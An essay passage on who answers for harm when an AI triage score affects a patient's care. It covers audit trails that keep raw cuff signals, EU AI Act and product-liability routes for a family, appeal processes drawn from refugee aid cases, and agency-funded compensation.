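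Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) recommends that organisations be able to examine a system's behaviour afterwards and that a human always be able to override it. But the company's account of In the Moment says the second phase enables "human-off-the-loop delegation". If nobody reviewed the man's case, there would be no clinician to blame, and the agency would need an audit trail even more. The trail would have to include the raw cuff signal, because the displayed values alone would make it look as if no one was at fault.

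His family's options depend heavily on where he died. In the EU, the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. New EU product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, could also let the family claim against the developer without proving negligence. In a country with weak courts, or in a hospital run by an organisation with immunity, they might have to rely on the agency's own complaints process.

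The National describes two refugees whose cases show how much such a process can matter. Razia was wrongly removed from a food register in a camp in Bangladesh, but she was back on it within a day because a chatbot passed her problem to a human decision-maker. Azmat, an elderly man who couldn't update his biometric data, lost his aid and had nobody to appeal to. In triage, an appeal has to work within minutes, so a relative who thinks a patient is getting worse should be able to have a clinician re-examine the patient without having to know that software was involved.

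An appeal after a death can't help the patient, but it can lead to an explanation and payment. The agency is best placed to provide both, because it holds the records, employs the clinician and has a contract with the developer. It could set aside money for injured patients before using the system, and pay without making the family prove whether the agency, the clinician or the developer was at fault. It would also have to tell the family that a score had affected the patient's care, since otherwise they would have no reason to ask about the cuff.
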